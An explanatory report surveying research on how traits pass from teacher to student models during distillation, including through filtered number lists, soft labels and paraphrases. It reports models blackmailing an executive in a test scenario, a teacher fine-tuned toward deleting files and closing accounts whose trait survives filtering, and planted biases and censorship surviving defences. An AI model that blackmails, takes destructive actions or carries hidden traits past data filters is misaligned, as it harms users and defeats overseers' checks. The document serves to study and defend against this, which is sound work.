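Blank and colleagues ran the full number experiment between two chat models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in both directions. None of the three animal preferences they tried clearly passed from teacher to student. A Qwen student of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0% before training. An OLMo student of a cat-loving Qwen teacher named them in 1.7%, up from 1.5%. The largest rise in the six tests was 1.3 percentage points, for dogs.

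Some rates fell sharply. The Qwen student of a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. Training on numbers evidently changes a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's favourite, so a comparison with the untrained model could hide a small amount of transfer, but not an effect as large as the one between identical models. When a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B taught a copy of itself, the student named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%.

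Belonging to the same model family was not enough to pass on the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same cat-loving teacher's numbers, the models' rates of choosing cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Traits may still pass between two models fine-tuned from the same base. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, OLMo-3-7B-Think, each model's steering vector for a trait helped predict the text, including numbers, that the other wrote with that trait. Blank and colleagues did not train either model on the other's numbers, but the result suggests that replacing T with another model fine-tuned from the same base would be no safer if that model had the same bad habit.

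Liu and colleagues selected training data to make transfer between model families more likely. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B to love owls and had each generate 40,000 lists of numbers. They then ranked each teacher's lists by preference gap, which measures how much more likely the untrained student is to produce a list when given the owl prompt, and trained the student on the top 10,000. The table shows how often the students named owls.

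| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

A Qwen student trained on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, while no student with a malicious teacher from another family averaged more than 0.83%. The Llama results are weak evidence here, since even numbers from a malicious Llama teacher barely affected a Llama student.

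The selected lists favoured owls by the student's own probabilities, and in five of the six cross-family pairs their average gap was larger than in the same-model case. The students also learned to predict the lists almost perfectly. But in the Qwen and Gemma students an early movement towards owls faded or reversed, and the Llama students moved away from owls almost from the start. Selecting promising examples in advance was not enough to keep the students moving towards owls over thousands of small training steps.

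A very large dataset can transfer a little of the trait to a student from another model family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students trained on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. A Llama-3.1-8B student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. Qwen students trained with the same data and settings named them in 57–80%. Each setting had only one run, though smaller runs with 200,000 lists showed the same difference.

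### Transfer by degree of kinship

Qwen and Llama differ in initial weights, pretraining text, architecture and much else, so a test between them cannot show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues separated these factors using small research models whose developers had varied one or two things at a time. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, from the research group EleutherAI. The others included versions of Pythia-410M and of one-billion-weight OLMo models. Some Pythia versions described as having different initial weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained replacements.

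Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers made a teacher by fine-tuning one on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog". The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of these continuations. The researchers then measured the probability the student gave to "dog" after 50 new sentence openings of the same kind. The matched control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model.

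A preference might pass from teacher to student under only a few training settings, so Tang and colleagues tried dozens for each pair of models. They counted a student as an exceedance if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control did for that pair and animal. For example, if the controls gave "dog" probabilities between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the settings, a student at 2.5% would not count, even if its matched control was at 0.5%.

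Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers took each group of runs with the same settings, treated one at random as the control, and counted the exceedances again. They repeated this 20,000 times. For Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, there were 5,010 exceedances among 26,879 real runs, while 95% of the random reassignments produced at most about 586. The table gives the results by kinship. Gains are relative to the matched control, and the last two columns cover exceedances only.

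| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
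| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row had far more exceedances than chance would produce, so teacher and student need not share initial weights, data, size or architecture for traits to transfer. But transfer was much stronger when they shared a base checkpoint. Even among Pythia models with the same initial weights, a different data order cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. These pairs still transferred somewhat more than Pythia pairs with nothing in common, but in OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no detectable advantage.

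The gains in the bottom rows, for very different models, are larger than the 0.8-point median for two versions of Pythia because the rows cover different animals. The median covers dogs, cats, lions and pigs, while the rows for different sizes and architectures cover only dogs, which transferred more easily. For dogs alone, the median gain was 5.6 points between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, compared with 49.0 for the same model.

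The length of training also affected the comparison. Transfer between identical Pythia models usually peaked after 3–10 passes through the data and then declined, while transfer between different Pythia models was on average still rising after 20 passes. Tang and colleagues compared students trained on the same numbers. The student with the teacher's own base stayed ahead at every point they measured in all 15 OLMo comparisons and 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons. In the other two, a student with a different base overtook it late in training.

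### Number frequencies

Tang and colleagues also investigated which feature of the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's continuations. They then took continuations by the unmodified base model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. If the teacher that preferred dogs began 1% of its continuations with 347, 347 made up about 1% of the new data, at positions unrelated to the prompt or the neighbouring numbers.

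In three versions of Pythia-160M, these artificial lists produced 40–92% as much transfer as the teacher's real ones. In four OLMo models they produced only 5–36% as much. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, transfer mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers. Pythia seems to respond to a cruder signal than those models do, which is a reason for caution in applying results from Pythia to larger chat models. Teacher and student shared a base in the test with artificial lists, so it does not show that frequencies explain transfer between different models.

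### When the teacher scores the text

A teacher from a different family offers much less protection in on-policy distillation with soft labels. In their experiments, Tang and colleagues trained each teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how widely people love bears. The student continued excerpts from ordinary pretraining text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The researchers screened out text that mentioned bears or used related words. The control students learned from a teacher trained on documents without animals.

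Among versions of Pythia-160M, every student ended with a stronger preference than its control, and teachers built on the student's own base had no consistent advantage. The researchers then paired Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia with a model from AMD, and small models from two generations of Qwen. In 26 of the 30 pairs of different models, the student's preference rose by an average of at least 2 points, a statistically significant gain. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base. The difference was about 30 points for two Pythia models taught by AMD's model.

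The teacher's probabilities can show the trait even when the text does not. A teacher that prefers bears may give "bear" a high probability at a point where the student wrote something else, and the student learns from that probability. Tang and colleagues tested this by training students only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the calculation. Transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from the high probabilities the teacher gives to animal names, without any hidden signal.

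### Transfer in one direction

How strongly a trait transfers between two models can depend heavily on which one is the teacher. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to larger Pythia models about as well as to a copy of itself, but it acquired little from any of them. With number lists, the researchers found large differences even among three Pythia models trained with nominally identical settings. One passed its preference for dogs strongly to the other two and acquired little from either.

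To study this, Tang and colleagues had checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining teach each other. The amount of transfer was close to a simple product:

transfer ≈ a × b

Here *a* measures how well the teacher's checkpoint passes on a preference, and *b* measures how readily the student's checkpoint acquires one. For example, if *a* were 0.8 and *b* were 0.5, the student's probability for the animal would rise by 40 points. The product *a* × *b* accounted for 85–97% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints. The two abilities develop separately, so a checkpoint can be a good teacher but a poor student.

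A team that tests a teacher only on a small student to save money can miss a trait that would pass to a larger one. In the four pairs where the bear preference did not pass, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion weights. The same preference passed readily among the larger models.

These experiments show that traits can transfer between different models, but not how often this would happen in a commercial pipeline. The models were small and had no chat training. The traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours, and the tests between larger models covered only bears. The strongest transfer through numbers between Pythia models often came after long training that had also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, although some transfer was detectable much earlier. The soft-label tests also required the two models to have compatible tokenisers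 (which divide text into tokens), because the researchers could compare probabilities only for tokens in both vocabularies.

### Ordinary answers between families

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students on correct answers to ordinary academic questions rather than on lists of numbers, which developers seldom use. For teachers, they trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other more reluctant. The teachers then answered questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so the students received the same questions and differed only in whose answers they learned from.

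The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. Granite avoided the harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the reluctant teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. The other two students shifted in the same directions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers built on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the effects were weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed from each other.

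The disposition also passed to the students when they wrote the answers and the Qwen teachers only scored them. In this setup, Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of cases with the reluctant teacher and 33.4% with the other teacher.

About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens, where the two Qwen teachers would have chosen different tokens. These were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Excluding them from training reduced the difference between the Granite students by 59% and between the Qwen2.5-7B students by 29%. Excluding the same number of other tokens did not consistently reduce it. Small choices of wording that no reader would connect with harm therefore carried much of the disposition to a student with entirely different weights.

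Filtered text can also differ in obvious ways that seem irrelevant. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which Tang and Yen cite as a case of transfer between families, compares filtered records of agents at work. A classifier that only counted words could always tell the biased teacher's records from the base model's. The biased teacher's plans averaged about 9–14 words, compared with about 65 for the base model's. A student from any family can learn to write short, abrupt plans.

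A skill can pass through ordinary answers to a student with the same base but not to one with a different base. In one experiment from *Beyond Owls*, the teacher was a Qwen3.6 model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. Training on its answers to general instructions improved letter counting by 16.8 points in a student with the same base. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. A possible explanation is that an attitude to risk affects how a model discusses many subjects, whereas skill at counting letters leaves no trace in general answers that a different model could use.

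### Conmy's experiments with open models

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) used open models to try to reproduce Google DeepMind's finding that traits can survive filtering. In each experiment, a teacher answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same mixture as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and a student from another model family was trained on the answers with LoRA.

The first trait was negative emotion. Google's Gemma 3 27B often expresses distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy used another model to find Gemma's answers with any negative emotion, even 1 on a scale of 10, and deleted all 1,011 of them before training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the rest. When a user repeatedly told the student it was wrong, its replies still scored 0.68 on average for negative emotion. Deleting all 1,988 answers flagged in any of several passes lowered the score only to 0.63. Both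 scores were higher than that of a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B.

The inherited distress was much milder than Gemma's, with many scores of 1 or 2. Conmy also tested two simple explanations for it. One was that the student had come to identify as Gemma and behaved the way it had read Gemma behaves. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as negative. The other was that longer replies gave the judge more chances to find something gloomy, but the difference remained when Conmy measured negative emotion per character.

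The second trait was blackmail, tested in an Anthropic scenario where the model can use an executive's affair as leverage. Conmy used a version that gives the model a goal that conflicts with the company's, and Gemma 4 31B blackmails the executive almost every time in that version. The student, a chat model with 120 billion weights called Nemotron 3 Super, did so in 7 of 150 tests (4.7%) before training and 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterwards. The rate was between 21% and 31% in each of three training runs.

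Deleting the 844 role-play prompts, which seemed the most likely source, had no effect (the rate was 26.2%). When Conmy instead had Qwen3.5-9B answer those prompts, the rate fell to 8.7%. The starting figure of 4.7% comes from an untrained Nemotron rather than a matched control student, so some of the rise could be a side effect of fine-tuning. But having Qwen write just 4.2% of the answers removed most of the rise, so Gemma's answers clearly mattered.

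The same teacher had no such effect on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which blackmailed in 0–1% of tests. Conmy considered whether Qwen lacked the skills the scenario requires, since it had no chat training. The evidence for this was weak, because both students engaged with the scenario and used its tools inconsistently. A Llama model with 3 billion weights blackmailed in at most 3% of tests, but it was too small to follow the scenario coherently. A different student can therefore fail to acquire a teacher's trait, though nobody could have predicted from the model families alone that Nemotron would acquire it and Qwen would not.

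The third experiment concerned false claims about Chinese politics. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts. Its answers to the 20,000 general prompts hardly mentioned China, and a classifier flagged only four as sensitive. Conmy deleted those four and trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on the rest. The student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama without this training.

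As with blackmail, the comparison is with an untrained base model, which has not learned to answer questions directly. Learning to do so from any teacher might have produced some false denials. In a further test, Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the data. The student's rate of denials rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 answered them truthfully. Conmy reports early follow-up work suggesting that Qwen's answers on politics in general may be responsible.

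By contrast, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a student that did not inherit its teacher's censorship. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained the student for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the student answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT based its finding on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one on another subject. It tested only one teacher and student and did not establish why the censorship had not carried over.

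The type of data might explain the disagreement. Answers about option prices and cash flows give a student fewer examples of how its teacher discusses people and institutions than 20,000 answers on every kind of subject do. Nobody has tested this by giving the same student both kinds of data. These experiments support using a teacher from another family when the data is narrow and a hidden signal is the main concern, but they don't support relying on it for general conversation or written explanations.

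### What another family costs

A new teacher has traits of its own. If the team replaced T with Gemma 4 31B to get rid of the threats, it would be choosing a model that blackmailed almost every time in Conmy's version of Anthropic's scenario. Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in only 2% of Conmy's tests, so choosing it would avoid most of the blackmail, but S might start denying facts about Chinese politics. The team can also look up the rewards and data that shaped T, but it will rarely have such a record for another company's model.

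Small experiments can be very cheap. Conmy paid about $3 to generate Gemma 3's answers and about $30 for a training run, though larger models and datasets cost far more.

Terms of use may be a greater obstacle. Providers of commercial models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the models' output. Some licences for downloadable models allow such training only on certain conditions. The team should check the terms for the exact model and version, and keep a copy with the record of the data.

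Some customers also care where a model comes from. According to Semafor, CTGT's founder finds that banks and other regulated firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because they fear inherited censorship. The coding company Cursor drew criticism for building one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Cursor started from Kimi's weights, but a company that only trains on a Chinese model's answers might face similar questions.

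A teacher with a different tokeniser limits the choice of method. The team can train S on any teacher's text, but to use the teacher's probabilities, it has to match two vocabularies. A commercial provider may not reveal those probabilities at all.

### Replacing T

T's 20,000 answers deal with office and programming questions, so they are mostly ordinary prose and code. Using a teacher from another family would probably weaken any signal that depends on B's exact weights, but it would do little to reduce a general attitude, such as treating colleagues as obstacles, that shows faintly in the wording of hundreds of emails.

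The team should therefore look first for a teacher that does not make threats, and only then consider its family. If T began making threats during reinforcement learning, the checkpoint from just before that stage might give nearly as good answers without the threats. It shares a base with S, but a shared base does harm only if the teacher has a harmful trait to pass on. However, S would also easily pick up any other unwanted trait of that checkpoint, including one the team has not thought to test for.

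A teacher's measured behaviour only partly predicts what it passes on, so a low score on a threat test is not enough to justify choosing it. When Tang and colleagues wrote the bear documents in the first person instead of the third, the teacher's preference for bears became stronger, but its students acquired less of it. In five of the pairs where another model's teacher had the greater effect, that teacher also had the weaker preference.

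A trial is more informative. The team could have each candidate answer the same 2,000 prompts, train a copy of B on each set of answers, and run the threat test on each trained copy. It should use B itself because a smaller stand-in might not pick up a teacher's traits as readily. The team also needs enough test runs to distinguish the candidates. If one trial student makes threats in 2 runs out of 100 and another in 5, the difference could easily be chance.

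## Filtering, rewriting and replacing generated answers

Suppose the team has kept T as its teacher, and T has answered all 20,000 prompts. The team can still change the data before it trains S, in four main ways:

- Drop answers by keyword. A script deletes every answer that contains a word such as "blackmail".
- Drop answers by model judge. Another language model scores each answer for threats or pressure, and the team deletes those that score above a limit.
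- Paraphrase. A model rewords each answer but keeps its meaning.
- Replace. The team keeps the prompt, throws away T's answer and has a different teacher write a new one.

Dropping an answer also removes its prompt from training, while paraphrasing and replacement leave every prompt in place.

### What dropping examples can do

Filtering works well when the harmful examples are openly harmful. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat answers. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions. The researchers then tested several ways of choosing 6,000 examples to delete. Random deletion lowered the rate only to 13.9%. A language model judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and deleting them lowered the rate to zero, even though 163 bad examples remained.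 A simple classifier that reads a model's activations, which takes much less compute, found 76.4% of the bad examples and lowered the rate to 2.7%.

OpenAI filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data, which removed visible examples of the habit of using them where they didn't belong.

The same methods did much worse on ordinary assistant data. Rosser and Lee took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint from before SFT and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 of Olmo's SFT examples. They studied seven behaviours that appeared after this training, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. In most cases this worked no better than deleting the same number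 of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the phrase less common in the model's answers. Stripping all the bold from the training text also did not reduce the share of answers that used bold type.

Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Deleting the examples that the judge or the classifier ranked highest made the model refuse less, and adding those examples to a dataset of coding problems restored refusal.

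Training on coding problems alone also produced the other behaviours, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned an assistant-like character before SFT, from earlier training data that included similar material, and that almost any SFT data brings it out. If so, some of these behaviours came from the checkpoint, not from whoever wrote the answers. Separating the two sources requires training one checkpoint on the same prompts with different teachers' answers, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini.

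### Three traits in Gemini

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual data. The released versions had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two groups behaved very similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, harmful answers and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. Pretraining and SFT therefore seem to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers do not extend this conclusion to other model families, and they note that it may change in later versions of Gemini.

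In June 2026, Google DeepMind followed this up by studying why filtering SFT data often fails. The study covered three traits that Gemini had after SFT alone and other models lacked: negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, date confusion, and blackmail in a modified version of Anthropic's scenario.

The researchers compared two complete pipelines. Gemini 3 Flash's pipeline produced a model with all three traits, and Olmo 3's produced a model without them. The pipelines differed in base model, prompts and answers, so any of these could have caused the difference. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the Gemini 3 Flash base and swapped in parts of the Olmo pipeline.

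The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four datasets from them. One contained the answers Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote new answers to all the prompts. They then trained a copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base on each dataset.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from Olmo. In the runs with Kimi and GLM, students' scores also tended to rise and fall with their teachers'. Because the prompts never changed, the answers must have made most of the difference. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they did not copy a fixed share of each trait.

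A model can also avoid blackmail by failing to recognise an opportunity for it. This may explain why Olmo 3 avoided blackmail, since it hardly ever recognised the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers recognised opportunities only slightly less often than the other versions did, and it was the least likely to use blackmail when it recognised one. A loss of ability therefore does not fully explain the change in its behaviour.

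Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made no significant difference. The base model also mattered, since Olmo scored significantly lower than Gemini when both trained on Olmo's data. The researchers suggest that some of Gemini's own prompts may provoke frustrated answers, or that neither set of prompts establishes how a model should react when told it is wrong. Changing the teacher might therefore have done little to reduce this trait in Gemini, although Conmy's student did inherit some negative emotion from Gemma 3, which is prone to distress.

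### Dropping prompts or replacing answers

The researchers next mixed Olmo's and Gemini's answers at random, in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and fewer of Gemini's answers seemed to be enough to produce it.

They then guessed which prompts might matter most. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts out of 10,000 for which either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They trained four models for each subset:

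| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Still absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Almost unchanged |

Between 5% and 8% of the answers determined whether the model had the trait, but dropping them had almost no effect. Conmy's blackmail experiment with open models showed the same pattern.

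The counts help to explain this. If the researchers drop the 734 date prompts, the student trains on 9,266 answers from Gemini, none of which mentions a date. Its behaviour with dates then has to come from its pretraining or from those other answers, which a date-confused model wrote. If the researchers replace the answers instead, the student trains on the same 9,266 plus 734 examples of a model handling dates normally.

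Removing a trait by replacing answers does not prove that the original answers caused it. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that replacing an answer changes a model more than deleting it does, so the new answers might have overridden a tendency that came from the whole dataset. This uncertainty matters less to a developer who only wants to remove the trait than to someone studying how traits pass from teacher to student.

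Finding the right prompts took some insight, because role-play prompts have no obvious connection to blackmail. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, so a student that learns to role-play the way Gemini does also learns to blackmail. They tried three other subsets: 210 prompts that one of the models refused, 89 refused prompts from a safety collection called WildGuardMix, and 2,327 prompts where an answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these affected date confusion by more than the amount of data would predict, but nearly all affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when Gemini's answers were used for only the 89 WildGuardMix prompts and Olmo's for the rest. A developer who mixes teachers therefore has reason not to dismiss a source just because it supplies less than 1% of the data.

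### Why the traits survived filtering

Google DeepMind listed seven possible reasons for the failure of filters, and the experiments count against several of them.

One possible explanation was that pretraining had already fixed the traits, so any SFT data would bring them out. This cannot explain date confusion or blackmail, since training on Olmo's answers removed both. Two other explanations concerned the prompts. They might contain too little information about how to behave in the test, so that the model reverts to behaviour learned in pretraining, or they might distort its behaviour even when the answers are faultless, as a dataset made only of trick questions could. Either could still explain negative emotion, but not date confusion or blackmail, because the same prompts with different answers gave different results for those two traits.

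Two further hypotheses concern the model's persona, the character it adopts as an assistant. The first is that the model learns during pretraining what "Gemini" is like, and SFT teaches it to be Gemini, flaws included. The researchers think a simple form of this is unlikely because the three traits responded so differently to the same changes. The second is that the SFT answers together fit a certain kind of assistant, which also has the trait. Deleting the obvious examples leaves thousands of others that fit the same character. The smooth rise in date confusion is mild evidence for the second hypothesis.

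The remaining two hypotheses are that faint versions of the trait escaped the filter, and that the student learned it subliminally from unrelated content. Earlier experiments had suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share initial weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones, so the researchers regarded their results as evidence against subliminal learning.

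That argument is now weaker because Tang and colleagues later found that preferences can pass through number lists between models with different initial weights. A difference in weights still makes subliminal learning less likely, since transfer in their experiments was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model, but it does not rule it out.

The replacement experiment separately shows that content mattered. Replacing the 734 answers that mentioned dates removed date confusion, whereas replacing 734 random answers would have lowered it only slightly. If the trait had passed entirely through signals unrelated to content, replacing the date answers should have had no more effect than replacing any others. Even so, the other 9,266 answers were enough to produce the trait when nothing contradicted them, and they could have done so through faint traces, a general character or a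 hidden signal. The traits Conmy studied also survived filtering when teacher and student came from different model families, which is easier to explain by faint traces or a general character than by a signal tied to particular weights.

### A filter that leaves its own pattern

The agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a study from April 2026, also acquired a trait from filtered data. Here the filter may have added to the problem. The main experiment had four steps:

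1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which the correct response was to delete a file, close an account or do something similar. This gave the teacher a strong preference for destructive actions.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. No task called for deletion, though the list of available tools still included destructive ones.
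3. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as words beginning with "delet" or "purg".
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action.

The experiment also included two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same style, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one. In a second test, the models could investigate before acting and saw the result of each action.

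| Model | Destructive first choice in a one-step plan | Multi-step runs that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the one-step result was unrelated to the trait. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and a student that learns this style will sometimes choose a destructive action. When the models could look around before acting, the controls behaved much more like the original Llama, but the destructive teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of its runs.

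The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave one-step rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so a developer who trained only the second student might have thought the filter was nearly sufficient. A Qwen student averaged 25.5% over three runs, compared with 16.2% before training, but one run fell to 3.6%, so this is weak evidence for transfer between model families. Llama students mostly obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction.

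A stricter filter did not help. Another language model checked the plans for any hint of destructive intent and removed one of 1,200 across the three runs. Students trained on the rest made a destructive first choice 41.8% of the time on average.

The filter also left an unrepresentative sample of the destructive teacher's plans, which a reader could not detect from single plans. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of that teacher's plans in the three runs, but at most three of the 400 from either control teacher. The destructive teacher's remaining plans covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts, and they were those in which it had not chosen a destructive tool.

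In an invented example, a teacher proposes deletion for every task about old files and never for tasks about reports. The filter therefore removes every plan about old files. Each remaining plan is harmless, but the student gets no examples of careful handling of old files, and the pattern of gaps reflects the teacher's preference. The researchers point out that the filter itself would carry the information here, and an attacker might exploit this.

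The evidence that this happened is suggestive at best. Teachers that lost more plans to the filter tended to have more destructive students, but the correlation could have arisen by chance, and those teachers may also have had a stronger preference to pass on. With models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the data, yet the trait still passed to the students. The students could not have been copying the actions in the surviving plans, because those actions were milder than the format-matched control teacher's. The researchers could not identify what carried the trait.

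A developer can at least measure the gaps that filtering leaves by counting deletions for each prompt and topic as well as in total. If a filter removes most answers on one topic, another teacher can supply replacements. The agent experiments did not include this step, but it worked for role-play and dates.

### Banning words and rewording answers

A developer can also prevent a teacher from writing certain tokens. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 16 traits and six formats without words, such as lists of numbers and strings of punctuation. They compared a prompted teacher with a neutral one, banned the character that the prompted teacher overused most at a given position, and generated the data again. A teacher prompted to love slugs wrote too many 8s as the second digit. When those were banned, it wrote too many 3s as the third digit,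 and when those were banned too, it wrote too many 8s as the third digit. A new excess appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts.

When Kim and Choi banned all digits, a snail-loving teacher model wrote "snail". When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the word's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

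However, the differences that remain in the data poorly predict what a student will learn. The widest ban preserved 81% of the difference in character frequencies between a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher, but it cut the preference passed to a student to about a quarter of its earlier level. Kim and Choi also traced the trait to a small circuit inside the teacher. Intervening on that circuit while the teacher wrote numbers halved the transfer, whereas the same intervention on an equal number of random components had no detectable effect.

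By contrast, data from teachers that had acquired the trait by fine-tuning showed no excess that moved from place to place. Fine-tuning had mainly made these teachers more likely to write the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment blocked this route of transmission. T also acquired its trait by fine-tuning, but that trait was a readiness to threaten people, which has no single word that the team could ban.

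Paraphrasing should disturb small choices of wording throughout an answer, which makes it an attractive defence against traits carried by those choices. Its effect depends heavily on which model does the paraphrasing. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated topics, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that a judge model rated above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that contained words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

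Students trained on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral paraphraser's. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2–3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the original sentences insulted dolphins, for instance by calling them vicious bullies, faithful paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A second judge found that the paraphraser had softened or reversed the insults in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

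If the team had T paraphrase clean answers from another model, it could therefore introduce T's traits into data that had none. Gisler and colleagues did not test the reverse, in which a clean model rewords T's answers, though the team would be more likely to do that. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of a deliberately planted sentiment survived filtering and paraphrasing. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy questions whether the filters caught everything associated with the subject, since a text can evoke London through rain or fish and chips without naming it. If Conmy is right, the result is better evidence that faint traces of a subject are hard to find than that traits pass through signals unrelated to content.

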